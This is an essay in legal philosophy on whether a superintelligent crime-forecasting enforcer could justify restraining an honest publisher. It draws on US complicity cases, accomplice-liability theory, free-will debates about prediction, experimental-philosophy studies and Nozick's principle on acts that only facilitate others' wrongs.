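In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies had known for years that the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money. All nine justices rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in a particular wrong, and the companies had treated the group much as they treated other users. The Court feared that a different ruling would make communications providers liable "merely for knowing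 that the wrongdoers were using its services" and failing to stop them.

Mexico's government made a similar claim about guns, alleging that American manufacturers knew certain dealers were supplying the drug cartels and kept selling to those dealers through distributors. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous court that an ordinary merchant does not become liable for every misuse of his goods just because he knows some buyers will misuse them. Mexico had not shown that the manufacturers knew who the rogue dealers were. Even if they had known, she thought it "far from clear" that selling to those dealers on the usual terms could ever count as aiding them. The Court ruled only on complicity and did not decide whether the manufacturers had legally caused the violence, so the decision does not settle the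 version of the claim based on foreseeability.

Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with a mail-order pharmacy, Direct Sales, whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, when an average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By weight, that is at least 300 times the normal amount. The pharmacy also offered the doctor special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. Both the pharmacy's knowledge and its effort to sell him more contributed to the conviction.

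*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026, concerned a company's knowledge of particular wrongdoers. The facts here come from Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices identifying accounts that were sharing music illegally. Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The appeal court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement. It reasoned that Cox had traced the infringement to specific users and kept serving them while believing that they would do it again.

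All nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intention only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Under this rule, Cox would not be liable even if it could predict perfectly which customers would infringe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the decision is likely to protect other companies too, including AI developers whose users infringe copyright.

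Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept a wider rule of liability. She noted that the common law sometimes infers intent when a person goes ahead knowing that a consequence is certain, or substantially certain. Sony's notices described what subscribers had already done, and Cox argued on appeal that past infringement did not prove that the same people were substantially certain to infringe again. A superintelligence's forecast that a particular person will commit a crime would supply that proof, so under Sotomayor's approach the law could treat an honest supplier who has the forecast as intending the crime.

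Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold video recorders in the 1980s without knowing which buyers would break the law, and had no further dealings with them. Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could disconnect them. A printed book is like the video recorder, but a publisher who lets readers log in to a website is more like Cox. If she learns that one of them is preparing an attack, it is harder for her to claim that she can do nothing about it.

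These rulings support publishers less than their unanimity suggests, because each concerned a particular statute and a very large business. They still show how reluctant American judges are to treat a business as complicit in a customer's wrongdoing merely because it knew about it.

### Answering for a risk that someone else carries out

English law is stricter. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, imagines a gun trader who sells a customer a gun knowing that the customer wants to kill somebody with it, although she does not want the victim to die. Kaiserman says that she would be guilty of murder as a secondary party because she knowingly helped, and he quotes a 1959 English judgment under which a seller can be an accomplice even if indifferent to whether the victim lives. He acknowledges that lawyers dispute exactly what an accomplice must know or intend. If knowledge is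 enough, though, a scientist who personally supplies her method to a predicted killer would probably be an accomplice to the killing.

She might be no better off if the enforcer predicted that the killer would have succeeded without her. In *State v. Tally*, an American case from 1894, the defendant told a telegraph operator not to deliver a warning to a man four brothers were riding to kill. The prosecution could not prove that the warning would have saved him. The court still held the defendant guilty, reasoning that help can be criminal even if the crime would have happened without it.

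Kaiserman thinks accomplice liability should be abolished, partly because it convicts people of crimes that others committed and partly because it ignores how much each accomplice helped. For example, an American court ruled that holding a thief's baby while he robbed a cash register amounted to theft. Kaiserman would instead hold people partly responsible for a harm if they freely and culpably contributed to it, in proportion to their contribution. This suits the publisher's case better than a conviction for murder, but it doesn't clear her, and her share of the responsibility could be large if the attack depended on her method.

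*The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* argues that a person is answerable for someone else's crime if she knowingly assists or intentionally encourages it. A beggar whose presence suggests to burglars that nobody polices the street does neither, so punishing him for their burglaries is unfair. The paper would allow such unfairness only where necessary to prevent extraordinarily grave harm, which could include an attack that kills thousands but not a burglary at a bank.

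Alexander and Ferzan's *Reflections on Crime and Culpability* (2018) goes further and makes risk the basis of all criminal blame. On their theory, a person is culpable when she consciously imposes a risk on others that her reasons do not justify. The risk can depend on another person's choice, so knowingly making it more likely that a stranger will do wrong can be culpable in itself. Her culpability does not depend on the result, so a scientist who recklessly publishes is as much to blame if the enforcer catches the killer in time as she would be if the killer succeeded.

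Under their theory, the honest publisher also avoids blame in other ways. They deny that negligence is culpable, because a negligent person has not noticed the risk, so the "should have realized" in section 448 would not justify blaming her. They also deny that merely preparing to impose a risk is culpable, so the scientist would be blameless while her paper was still at the printer. They accept that some harms further down the causal chain do not count against a person. They treat merchants as a hard case, because a shopkeeper who knows that one of today's customers will poison somebody still seems entitled to open the shop.

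Alexander and Ferzan's view is the most convincing explanation of why a forecast matters morally. It doesn't require the reader to be any less free or the publisher to want the crime. But judging the publisher on this view also means weighing her reasons, and the scientist's reasons may be very good.

### The enforcer's warning

Suppose the enforcer shows the scientist its forecast and she decides to publish anyway. The enforcer then proposes to stop her because she is knowingly helping a killer, although she knows this only because the enforcer told her. It seems to have created the fault that it uses to justify restraining her, and it could do the same to anyone whose work it could truthfully connect with a future crime.

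Its defenders can reply that information often changes what people may do. A driver who starts to reverse out of a garage does nothing wrong until a neighbour shouts that a child is behind the car. If she keeps reversing, the fault is hers, not the neighbour's. Officials similarly warned Direct Sales about its customers. Under American copyright law, too, a website that hosts users' material can lose a legal protection if it ignores a proper takedown notice.

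The example of the driver works because everybody already agrees that she may not reverse over a child she knows is there, but people disagree about whether a scientist may publish a useful method when she knows that one reader will misuse it. A warning gives the scientist that knowledge, but the knowledge makes publishing wrong only if some independent rule forbids it. Section 842(p) is such a rule for instructions sent to a man who the sender knows is planning a bombing. American law has no similar rule for general publication by someone who wants no crime. The record companies tried to create liability by sending Cox notices in bulk, but Ochoa points out that Congress had exempted internet access providers from the notice-and-takedown rules.

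The enforcer could avoid the puzzle by keeping the forecast to itself, but then it could not argue that the publisher knew. It would also be hiding a predicted killing from someone who might willingly prevent it. Many scientists would leave out a dangerous step or delay the paper without being restrained if they saw convincing evidence, which is a good reason to warn them whether or not the warning has legal consequences.

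A publisher who wanted to keep her freedom might refuse to open the enforcer's letter. But under the doctrine of wilful blindness, which Ochoa explains through a patent case from 2011, courts treat a person as knowing a fact if she believes it is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A scientist who suspects that the letter names a killer and burns it unread would probably meet both conditions, while one who never thinks to ask for a forecast would not. If the enforcer answered every inquiry for free, however, a court applying section 448 might decide that she should have asked, and consulting the enforcer would then become a routine duty for anyone publishing technical work.

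A warning that identifies an individual reader also harms that reader. The scientist, a stranger to him, is told that he will become a murderer, perhaps years before he has thought of it, and he has no chance to reply. A warning about readers in aggregate exposes nobody, but it gives the scientist little information that she could not have guessed.

Even after a valid warning, Alexander and Ferzan's theory requires someone to judge whether the scientist's reasons justify the risk. That means comparing the patients her method would save with the people one reader would kill. A legislature or a jury could attempt the comparison, but the enforcer's authority to prevent force and fraud does not extend to deciding how much a cure is worth.

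## Whether a predicted choice is still free

The voluntariness version of the intervening-agency doctrine protects a publisher only if the reader who does the harm chooses freely. A supporter of restraint can accept that rule and argue that a forecast shows the reader was not free. If the enforcer knew on Tuesday that a reader would break into the bank on Friday, perhaps the reader was never going to do anything else. His decision would then not excuse the publisher, just as a dog's bite does not excuse the owner who released it.

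This argument assumes that a predictable choice is also determined, compelled or manipulated. A choice is predictable if somebody with enough information could forecast it. It is determined if earlier events and the laws of nature allow only one outcome. It is compelled if a threat or an irresistible urge leaves the person no real alternative. It is manipulated if somebody else controls it by bypassing the person's judgment, for example through a device in the brain.

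A choice can be predictable, compelled or determined without meeting the other two conditions. Anyone can predict that a loving father will refuse to sell his daughter for ten pounds, but nothing compels him to refuse. A gunman who picks a bank clerk at random compels her to open the safe, though nobody could have forecast that she would. A choice can also be determined and still be unpredictable in practice. Rummens and Cuypers note in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (2010) that no finite predictor could measure the state of the universe precisely enough to forecast everything in it.

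Compulsion matters in ordinary moral judgment and in law. Martin and Cushman (2016) report that people condemn someone less for a bad outcome if he was forced into the act that caused it. Lord Bingham's exceptions in *Kennedy* included duress and necessity, but not predictability. A supporter of restraint therefore has to show that a forecast reveals something about the reader, beyond his predictability, that makes him unfree.

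### Knowing and causing

Christian philosophers faced a similar problem with God's foreknowledge. If God already knows that a man will sin, it seems the man cannot avoid sinning. Augustine answered in *On Free Choice of the Will* that foreknowing a sin does not force anyone to commit it, just as remembering an event does not force it to have happened. In *The Consolation of Philosophy*, Boethius compared God's knowledge to eyesight. Someone who watches a man walking cannot be wrong that he is walking, but watching him does not make him walk.

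Boethius's example exposes the mistake of concluding that a person must do something because someone knows he will. Nobody can know something false, so it must be true that if the enforcer knows a reader will rob the bank, the reader will rob it. But that does not make the robbery itself necessary, and it may still depend on what the reader decides.

Rummens and Cuypers give a modern example in which somebody predicts that a man will help his neighbour fix a garden shed the next day. The man sees no good reason to refuse, so he helps. It would be strange to say that he lost his freedom because the prediction fitted his personality and his reasons.

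This reply shows that the forecast does not cause the crime, but not that the reader is free. The enforcer must base its forecast on facts such as the reader's debts, past conduct or brain state, and those facts might leave him only one possible choice. Boethius also placed God outside time, so that God sees every event as present and, strictly speaking, foresees nothing. The enforcer, however, makes its forecast in advance, so when the reader chooses, the forecast is already part of a past he cannot change.

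### A reader who responds to reasons

For compatibilists, whether the reader's decision is free depends on the kind of causes that produced it. Buckareff lists several compatibilist tests in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. One is whether the process that produced the act responds to reasons, including moral ones. Another is whether the person can understand moral reasons and control his conduct by them.

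A bank robber can ordinarily respond to reasons, including moral ones. He would have gone home if he had seen a police car outside, and he might have gone home if he had learned that the vault held a hospital's payroll. He also understands that the money belongs to other people. A dog may respond to a shout or a stick, but it cannot understand that the postman has a right not to be bitten. People differ from dogs in this way however accurately a superintelligence can predict what both will do.

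The enforcer's abilities could help prove that the reader is responsible. To forecast him well in changing circumstances, it would have to know what he would do if the guard came back early or a friend begged him to stop. If his predicted conduct changes with the reasons he has, the forecasts are evidence that he responds to reasons. If he would inject himself or set the fire whatever anyone said or did, the forecasts are evidence of compulsion. On a compatibilist view, the enforcer would therefore have to find out why a reader is predictable before it could say whether his act breaks the causal chain.

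Moore denies that choices break causal chains but defends free will in his book *Mechanical Choices*. List's (2022) reply, also titled *Mechanical Choices*, sets out Moore's test. Under this test, the reader could have done otherwise if he would have acted differently had he chosen to, and would have chosen differently had he wanted to badly enough. Both conditions can be true of a robber whose decision was determined. The second is meant to be false of an addict whose craving would defeat even a strong wish to stop.

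List thinks this test is too weak. It establishes what would have happened if the robber had wanted something else, but he may have been unable to want anything else. List argues that blame requires a real alternative, and that people can have one even in a physically determined world, because alternatives exist at the level of agency. A complete description of the robber's atoms might allow only one future, while a description of his beliefs and aims leaves several open. On this account, even a perfect forecast from physics would not show that the robber lacked a choice. *No Easy Compatibilism* disputes this and other recent attempts to reconcile free will with determinism.

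### Very accurate and infallible forecasts

Libertarians about free will (not necessarily about politics) are incompatibilists who believe that people make free choices, so they think some choices are undetermined. They have little reason to worry about a forecast that is very accurate but not infallible. A man with large debts, a criminal record and a set of stolen keys may be 99% likely to rob the bank, and a libertarian can say that his character and circumstances strongly incline him to do it without determining that he will. He could still have gone home, and the forecast would have been wrong.

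Some philosophers doubt that the remaining 1% chance of going home makes the robber any freer. If nothing about him explains why he would go home one time and rob the bank another, the difference looks like luck. Mackie (2018), in *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance*, points out that this old objection to incompatibilist accounts of freedom also concerns many compatibilists, since they believe that people are free whether or not determinism is true. If the objection succeeds, an undetermined choice may be no freer than a determined one. But the forecast's accuracy does not create this problem, which would be worse for a choice that was 50% likely.

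The case is different if the enforcer not only gets every forecast right but cannot get one wrong. If it wrote on Tuesday that the man would rob the bank on Friday, he could go home instead only if it had written something different, and he seems to have no power over that. This resembles the consequence argument, which says that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the distant past and the laws of nature, and neither is up to us. According to *No Easy Compatibilism*, traditional compatibilists have to deny that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and either denial has a theoretical drawback.

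A libertarian about free will can deny that the enforcer could be infallible about a free choice. On this view, anyone who stipulates that it is infallible about the robber also stipulates that he is not free. No evidence could force the libertarian to accept that the enforcer is infallible. Even if it made a million forecasts and all of them came true, a statistician could conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate was below about three in a million. That still allows for readers who might have done something else.

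The argument from prediction therefore succeeds on these grounds only if incompatibilism is true and the forecasts either are infallible or at least show that the choices were determined, which near certainty alone does not establish.

### When the enforcer shapes the reader

So far the enforcer has only watched. It would affect a reader's freedom more directly if it also influenced what he did. The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses cases of this kind, which Buckareff sets out, to argue against compatibilism. In every version, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons and passes the usual compatibilist tests. In one, neuroscientists press a button just before he starts deliberating. This makes him reason more selfishly and guarantees that he will decide to kill. In another, they programmed him at his creation to reason selfishly. In a third, his family and community trained him to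 do so. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom says that Plum is not responsible when the scientists press the button, and that no difference between one version of the case and the next is important enough to make him responsible in a later one. He concludes that the ordinary Plum is not responsible either. Compatibilists can reply that even the manipulated Plum is responsible, or that manipulation differs from ordinary causes. Buckareff defends a reply of the second kind. He thinks that when the scientists intervene directly, Plum does not act intentionally at all, because the process that leads to the murder passes through their intentions. A machine that intervened on its designer's behalf would have the same effect, because it would be carrying out the designer's intention.

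By that standard, an enforcer that altered a reader's brain to make him rob the bank would destroy his agency, so his act could no longer break the causal chain between the publication and the robbery. The enforcer's own act would break it instead, and the reader would be the enforcer's innocent agent, like the drugged young offenders in Gardner's example. An enforcer therefore cannot justify restraining a publisher by citing a crime that it is about to cause itself.

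Less drastic influence is harder to classify. If the enforcer truthfully tells a reader that the bank is badly guarded, the reader still decides what to do with the information, and under *Kennedy* even urging him on would not make the enforcer the cause of his choice. If the enforcer lies to him about who owns the money, his choice is not informed. If it warns his employer, who dismisses him, he may rob the bank because he has lost his job. He still acts for his own reasons, so the robbery is his, but the enforcer's warning helped cause the robbery it had predicted. The enforcer would then have to count its own conduct among the causes before blaming the publisher.

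If Pereboom is right about the ordinary Plum, no one whose choices are determined is responsible for them. The publisher's decision to publish is presumably as determined as the reader's decision to steal, so neither would be answerable for the harm. Someone who holds this view could still favour restraint to protect people, as a health officer might quarantine a blameless patient, but would have to give up the argument that the publisher's own responsibility permits it.

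### Asking people about perfect prediction

Some neuroscientists and philosophers have claimed that accurate brain scanning would show that free will is an illusion. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, tested whether ordinary people agree. They asked people to imagine a woman called Jill who wears a brain scanner for a month. Scientists use it to predict every decision she will make, including how she will vote on election day, with 100% accuracy and before she is aware of deciding. Sometimes she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too. The scientists cannot alter her brain activity.

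In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson report the responses of 122 Georgia State University students to this story. About 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, and 90% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% thought people would lack free will if the technology existed. Eighty percent thought such a scanner was possible, so most had not dismissed the story as fantasy.

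In a second version, which 166 people read, the scientists could also change Jill's decisions without her knowledge. When they did so, 80% said that she lacked free will and 74% that she was not responsible. When they left her decisions alone, 74% agreed that those decisions were free, compared with 91% when the scientists could only predict. This version is closer to the enforcer's position, because an enforcer powerful enough to police a society could probably do more to readers than predict their decisions.

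In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017) suspected that many people were not really imagining perfect prediction. They gave the same story to a new group, and again 94% of those who read about prediction alone said Jill chose freely. But 69% of these people said she could have voted for someone else even after the brain activity that predicted her vote, and 84% said she could have changed her mind once she became aware of what she was going to do. When they used a simpler decision, pressing a button with the left or right hand, 62% still said she could have changed her mind.

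Rose and colleagues conclude that people saw Jill as free because they tacitly changed the story so that her decision remained open. A compatibilist can object that "could have" is ambiguous. It may mean only that Jill would have voted differently if she had wanted to, which is consistent with a perfect forecast. To address such objections, the experimenters asked other participants to imagine the universe re-created exactly as it was just before Jill chose a hand. On average, they gave a 33% chance that she would use the other hand, and 69% of them gave an answer other than 0% or 100%.

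That result is suggestive, but 48% of people also gave an intermediate answer when the scientists were controlling Jill's hand. They can hardly all have thought her choice was open, and some may have been unsure which hand it would be. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, found a similar problem when they re-examined two classic studies that seemed to show ordinary people are compatibilists. Together, the experiments give good evidence that people do not regard a choice as unfree merely because someone forecasts it very accurately. They give much weaker evidence about a forecast that could not fail, because many participants may never have imagined one.

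### How people judge causes

For the publisher, it also matters whether people would treat the reader's act as the cause of the harm. English judges have repeatedly said that legal causation follows common sense, and Lord Wright said that it should be understood as "the man in the street" understands it. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, starts from this view and compares Hart and Honoré's account with the results of psychological experiments.

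One of these experiments used an example from Hart and Honoré's book. Someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken, and just as the flames are dying, a stranger pours petrol on them and the forest burns down. As Summers recounts, McClure and colleagues found that people gave more causal importance to a person who revived the fire than to a wind that revived it. Later experimenters found that people preferred voluntary causes to physical ones even when both were equally likely to produce the result. This supports the voluntariness version, since a voluntary act seems to matter to people for reasons other than its low probability.

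Probability still has some influence. Summers cites research, including Kominsky and colleagues (2015), which found that people give more causal weight to statistically unusual events. They might therefore give somewhat less weight to a robber's decision if the enforcer had shown it to be routine. In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) studied chains of events that ended badly. People rated intentional acts as more causal than unintentional ones, and gave higher ratings for both cause and blame when the person acting could foresee the outcome. The robber's intention would increase the causal weight people gave his act, but a forecast delivered to the publisher would probably increase her share of cause and blame too, because she could then foresee the outcome.

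*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) examined cases in which one man tells another to attack a woman, who dies. When 90 people rated each man's causal responsibility from 0 to 100, the attacker averaged 90 and the instigator 75. In a later experiment with 136 people, the instigator's rating was about 80 when he had asked only for a beating and 89 when he had asked for a killing. Whether the attacker meant to kill made no significant difference.

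This fits poorly with a strict voluntariness version, which implies that the attacker's deliberate killing should separate the instigator from the death. Cheung and colleagues conclude that an intervening act weakens the causal chain in people's minds without breaking it. But the instigator wanted an attack and asked for one, whereas the publisher wants no crime, so his high ratings are a poor guide to how people would rate her. The experiments also did not test cases in which someone published material useful to thousands of innocent people.

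Such findings can show what judges are probably appealing to when they invoke common sense, and how a jury might respond to a publisher who had seen a forecast. They can also shift the burden of argument. If most people think that a predictable robber is free, someone who disagrees needs more than the fact that the robbery was predicted. But the findings cannot settle whether people are right, since a majority could be wrong about free will or unfair to an unpopular publisher. Even Hart and Honoré, as Summers stresses, allowed that the law need not follow ordinary ideas about causation.

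### The reader who defies the forecast

Suppose that at noon the enforcer must write on a card whether a reader will break into the bank that night, and then show him the card. The reader hates being told what he will do, so he will do the opposite of whatever the enforcer writes. The enforcer therefore cannot write a correct forecast, however much it knows about him.

Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Rummens and Cuypers illustrate it with a voter in a referendum who resolves to do the opposite of whatever is predicted. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the act, each either 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds only if *P* = *A*, but the voter's resolution ensures that *A* = not-*P*. Both can be true only if *P* = not-*P*, which is impossible. More computing power would not help, because the difficulty arises from the prediction becoming one of the causes of the act it describes,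 not from missing information.

Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, asks whether anything could stop a person whose policy was to act against every prediction, and most of us would say that nothing could. His defiance would not prove that he has free will, because, as Rummens and Cuypers point out, a programmer could write a simple program that outputs 1 whenever it receives 0, and 0 whenever it receives 1. Nobody can give that program a correct forecast of its own output either, and it has no free will. A later paper, *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024), argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable.

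The enforcer can still predict the reader's choice despite the paradox. If it writes that he will stay at home, it can know privately that he will break in. An observer outside the universe, whose prediction could not affect anything, could forecast the whole episode. But the enforcer is inside the universe and has to deal with the reader, so its forecast of the break-in is correct only as long as he does not find out about it.

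A forecast of that kind is less than certain because it holds only if nobody tells the reader about it, and that is partly up to the enforcer. The enforcer would mislead the publisher by presenting the bank break-in as settled when a short message to the reader would prevent it. The forecast may also be hard to keep secret. A publisher who has learned the reader's name might telephone him, and the reader might guess the reason if the enforcer suddenly stopped a work he was waiting for.

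Some readers would respond in the opposite way. Rummens and Cuypers mention a person who always fulfills a prediction revealed to him. If the enforcer tells such a reader that he will break in, he decides that resistance is pointless and breaks in. If it tells him that he will stay at home, he stays. Either forecast would come true, so the enforcer's choice of what to write on the card would determine whether the bank was robbed, and the enforcer could hardly treat the robbery as merely foreseen.

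Other forecasts would still be accurate if the people they concern learned of them. A committed terrorist who learns that the enforcer expects him to use the scientist's method may carry on, because he has wanted to kill for years and the news gives him no reason to stop. The enforcer can predict his choice more confidently than the defiant reader's. But a compatibilist would hold him fully responsible for the attack, because he is predictable due to a firm purpose of his own.

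## Nozick's rule on acts that only help others do wrong

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that the likelihood of an attack cannot alone justify stopping a publication. In his view, it also matters whether the harm still depends on a reader's decision to do wrong.

### The roulette wheel

Nozick starts with the usual view of when a country may strike first. It may do so if its neighbour is about to attack, or has announced that it will attack once its army is ready, but not merely because the neighbour is getting stronger and might attack one day. The obvious explanation is that an attack is more likely in the first situation.

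To test this explanation, Nozick compares two cases with equal probabilities. In the first, neutral experts see a 20% chance that the growing neighbour will attack within ten years. In the second, the neighbour has built a weapon that has a 20% chance of conquering the country and will otherwise do nothing. The neighbour is committed to using it within a week, and the countdown has begun. The country may attack in self-defence in the second case, although the risk is the same as in the first. Nozick thinks it could do so even if the neighbour were spinning a roulette wheel with a 2.5% chance of inflicting the damage of a war.

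Once the neighbour's wheel is spinning, the harm can follow without any new decision, so others may intervene if the risk is high enough. But a country that is only arming itself must still decide to attack, and may never do so.

Nozick tentatively concludes from these cases that an act is not wrong, and that nobody may prohibit it, if it is harmless without "a further major decision to commit wrong". The act loses this protection if the person plans it as a step towards the later wrong. This principle would also protect publishing the bank alarm plans, because people would tolerate the publication if they knew nobody would decide to misuse the plans.

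The enforcer's forecast of what readers will choose is irrelevant under this test, because the result depends on what would happen if no reader chose to do wrong. Someone who publishes plans that will certainly lead to a burglary therefore has the same protection as someone who publishes plans that probably won't.

The scientific method also passes the test, but only for deliberate attacks, because a well-meaning chemist might release a poison by accident. Suppose the enforcer forecasts that publication will lead to 1,000 deaths in an attack and two in laboratory accidents. Under Nozick's principle, only the two accidental deaths could count in favour of a ban, and the enforcer would still have to show that an accident is a kind of force. Many people will find it hard to accept that the 1,000 deaths in the attack don't count.

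### How long the enforcer must wait

Nozick gives several versions of the principle without choosing between them. Suppose a burglar reads the alarm plans on Monday and decides to rob the bank, buys a drill on Tuesday, and breaks in on Friday night. The version that allows the most prohibition lets the enforcer prohibit wrong decisions and the acts that carry them out, as well as dangerous acts that need no further wrong decision, so the enforcer could stop the burglar when he buys the drill.

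A stricter version allows the superintelligence to prohibit only the last wrong decision necessary for the crime, so it would have to wait until the burglar makes that decision on Friday. The strictest version allows it to prohibit only passing the last clear point at which he could reverse that decision, so it might have to let him walk up to the vault.

All the versions protect the honest publisher, because she has made no wrong decision and the last wrong decision is the burglar's. The choice between versions matters more for what the enforcer may do to the reader. If the reader is preparing a mass killing, the strict versions leave very little time to stop him, so the enforcer has good reason to prefer the most permissive version. But that version is also the least secure for the publisher, because it protects her only if her decision to publish is not itself wrong. On Alexander and Ferzan's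 theory, her decision could be wrong if she knew of the attack and her reasons did not justify the risk. Nozick could answer that her decision is not wrong if it would be harmless without the reader's decision, but that answer relies on his original principle, which someone who shares Alexander and Ferzan's view will also reject.

Nozick considers the objection that waiting can make a harm more difficult to prevent. In his example, firms called protective agencies sell protection against crime where there is no state. One agency is growing so strong that its rival will soon be unable to resist any wrongs it commits. Nozick says it is "not absurd" to forbid the rival from interfering, provided that the growing agency has good reasons for expanding and has not committed itself to doing wrong. By the same reasoning, the enforcer may not stop the scientist merely because nobody can recall her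 method once it is public.

Nozick leaves the principle unfinished because any version of it is enough for his argument about the agencies. He has argued that a dominant agency may forbid others to punish its clients by unreliable methods, and he needs to show that this argument would not also let the agency forbid people to join a rival. He says he need not supply the theory behind the principle, so its support comes mainly from examples like the roulette wheel.

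### Decisions already made

Those examples mostly concern one agent who may do wrong later, such as a country that is building up its army but can still choose peace. A publisher cannot take back what thousands of people have read. From her point of view, publication looks more like spinning the wheel, because she has nothing left to do or decide once the work is out.

Nozick would probably answer that the publisher has not aimed at any wrong. He says his principle focuses on whether a person has already made a "thrust toward wrong" that is now out of his hands. A published work is out of the publisher's hands, but if her purpose is honest, she has made no such thrust.

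The rule faces a more serious difficulty when a reader has already decided to kill. Nozick treats a process as dangerous if it can cause harm without a significant new decision, even if someone must reaffirm an old one. He also counts a commander's order as sufficient, although soldiers must still obey it. Suppose a terrorist resolved years ago to kill as many people as possible and lacks only a method. When the scientist's paper appears, he merely carries out his old decision, so it is no longer clear that her publication is harmless without a *further* decision to do wrong.

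The principle therefore protects the scientist better against a forecast that a contented student will become a killer, because the student has not yet decided to kill. But the terrorist has already decided, which also makes him a better target for the enforcer. On the most permissive version, the enforcer may stop him as soon as he acts on his plan, and it would need a further reason to silence the scientist instead.

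Nozick leaves open what to do about acts that seem to have no purpose except helping wrongdoers. An example would be a leaflet, sold by its author outside a prison, that gives one bank's alarm code and the times of the guard's rounds. Such acts are the clearest candidates for prohibition, but Nozick wonders whether someone could always imagine an eccentric with a legitimate reason for them. A superintelligence might be able to discover the author's real purpose. That would help it deal with the leaflet, but knowing an honest publisher's motives would give it no grounds for restraining her.

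Nozick is less protective of people who try to make others do wrong. The wrongdoer's guilt does not by itself excuse them, because he denies that one person's responsibility reduces another's. If two people commit a murder together, each may receive the full sentence of *n* years, not *n*/2. The publisher therefore cannot rely on the burglar's guilt as a defence and needs to argue separately that she did nothing wrong.

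### Readers as mechanisms

Nozick's definition of preventive restraint covers only restraints on people who might themselves violate others' rights. He includes curfews, weekly reports to an official, gun control laws, and detention based on a prediction of crime, but excludes laws against publishing bank alarm plans. Although he gives no reason, the exclusion follows from his definition, because a ban on the plans restrains a publisher for burglaries that somebody else might commit. His principle on facilitating crime already rules out such bans, so the exclusion does not mean that he approves of them.

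Nozick cannot condemn preventive restraint simply for coming before any harm, because the ban on private punishment is also preventive. Every legal system has this ban, partly because private punishers might make mistakes, although many would make none. Nozick says he does not know whether justice allows a distinction between this ban and other preventive restraints. His best suggestion again relies on the further decision. If the feared crime depends on a choice the person has not yet made, nobody may restrain him for it.

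Nozick makes an exception, saying that restraint may seem legitimate to the extent that people are viewed as "mechanisms now set into operation" and unable to make a future decision. He adds, with a question mark, that the same may hold if they are viewed as unable to decide *against* the wrong.

Predicting a burglary does not justify viewing the burglar as someone who will make no decision, or as someone who cannot decide otherwise. If the enforcer makes its prediction by working out how he will weigh the money against the risk of prison, it is predicting a decision, so it cannot also claim that he will make none. Knowing that he will decide to steal also does not show that he is unable to decide otherwise, since a predictable choice can still be free. Nozick says only that restraint may *seem* legitimate to people who view others in these ways. If the enforcer treated predictability as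 proof that someone is a mechanism, it would also have to regard the publisher and the bank's law-abiding customers as mechanisms, since it could presumably predict their conduct just as well.

Some readers may be unable to choose what they do with a work. If a man has an irresistible compulsion to start fires, reading a work on incendiaries may lead him to start one without any decision he could have made differently. The enforcer would then have grounds to restrain him, and the publisher's position would be weaker, because no further decision would separate her act from the harm. Even so, keeping the work from one compulsive reader would restrict freedom far less than keeping it from everyone.

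### Paying the publisher

Where preventive restraint is permissible at all, Nozick requires those who gain security from it to compensate the person they restrain, because that person might have harmed nobody. A publisher who will certainly harm nobody herself seems to have at least as strong a claim to compensation, although Nozick does not discuss her case.

The payment need only cover the disadvantages that the restraint imposes. Nozick's example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. The public need not pay his whole taxi bill, because he would have spent money on a car if he could drive. If he needs $6,000 a year for taxis and a car would have cost him $4,500, the public owes him $1,500.

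The same calculation applies to the publisher of the alarm plans. Suppose the best substitute for printing them is independent inspections that grade the banks without revealing their alarms. The inspections cost $60,000, and printing the plans would have cost her $15,000. The banks and customers who benefit from the ban would owe her the difference, $45,000.

Full compensation could be higher. If she would have earned $35,000 by selling the plans but will give the bank grades away, she needs $80,000 to be as well off as she would have been. Nozick does not say exactly when a lost profit counts as a disadvantage. He suggests that a disadvantaged person is hampered in certain activities compared with others. This would probably include a publisher who could no longer earn her living.

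Nozick's objection to having the enforcer buy her silence at whatever price she accepts is that only the restrained person can supply his own restraint, so he could charge a monopoly price. The buyers would gain only a lower risk of a wrong they would not have faced if he did not exist. Nozick's own payment is smaller because he treats the danger as a reason to restrain the person without payment, and the chance that he would have harmed nobody as a reason to compensate him in full.

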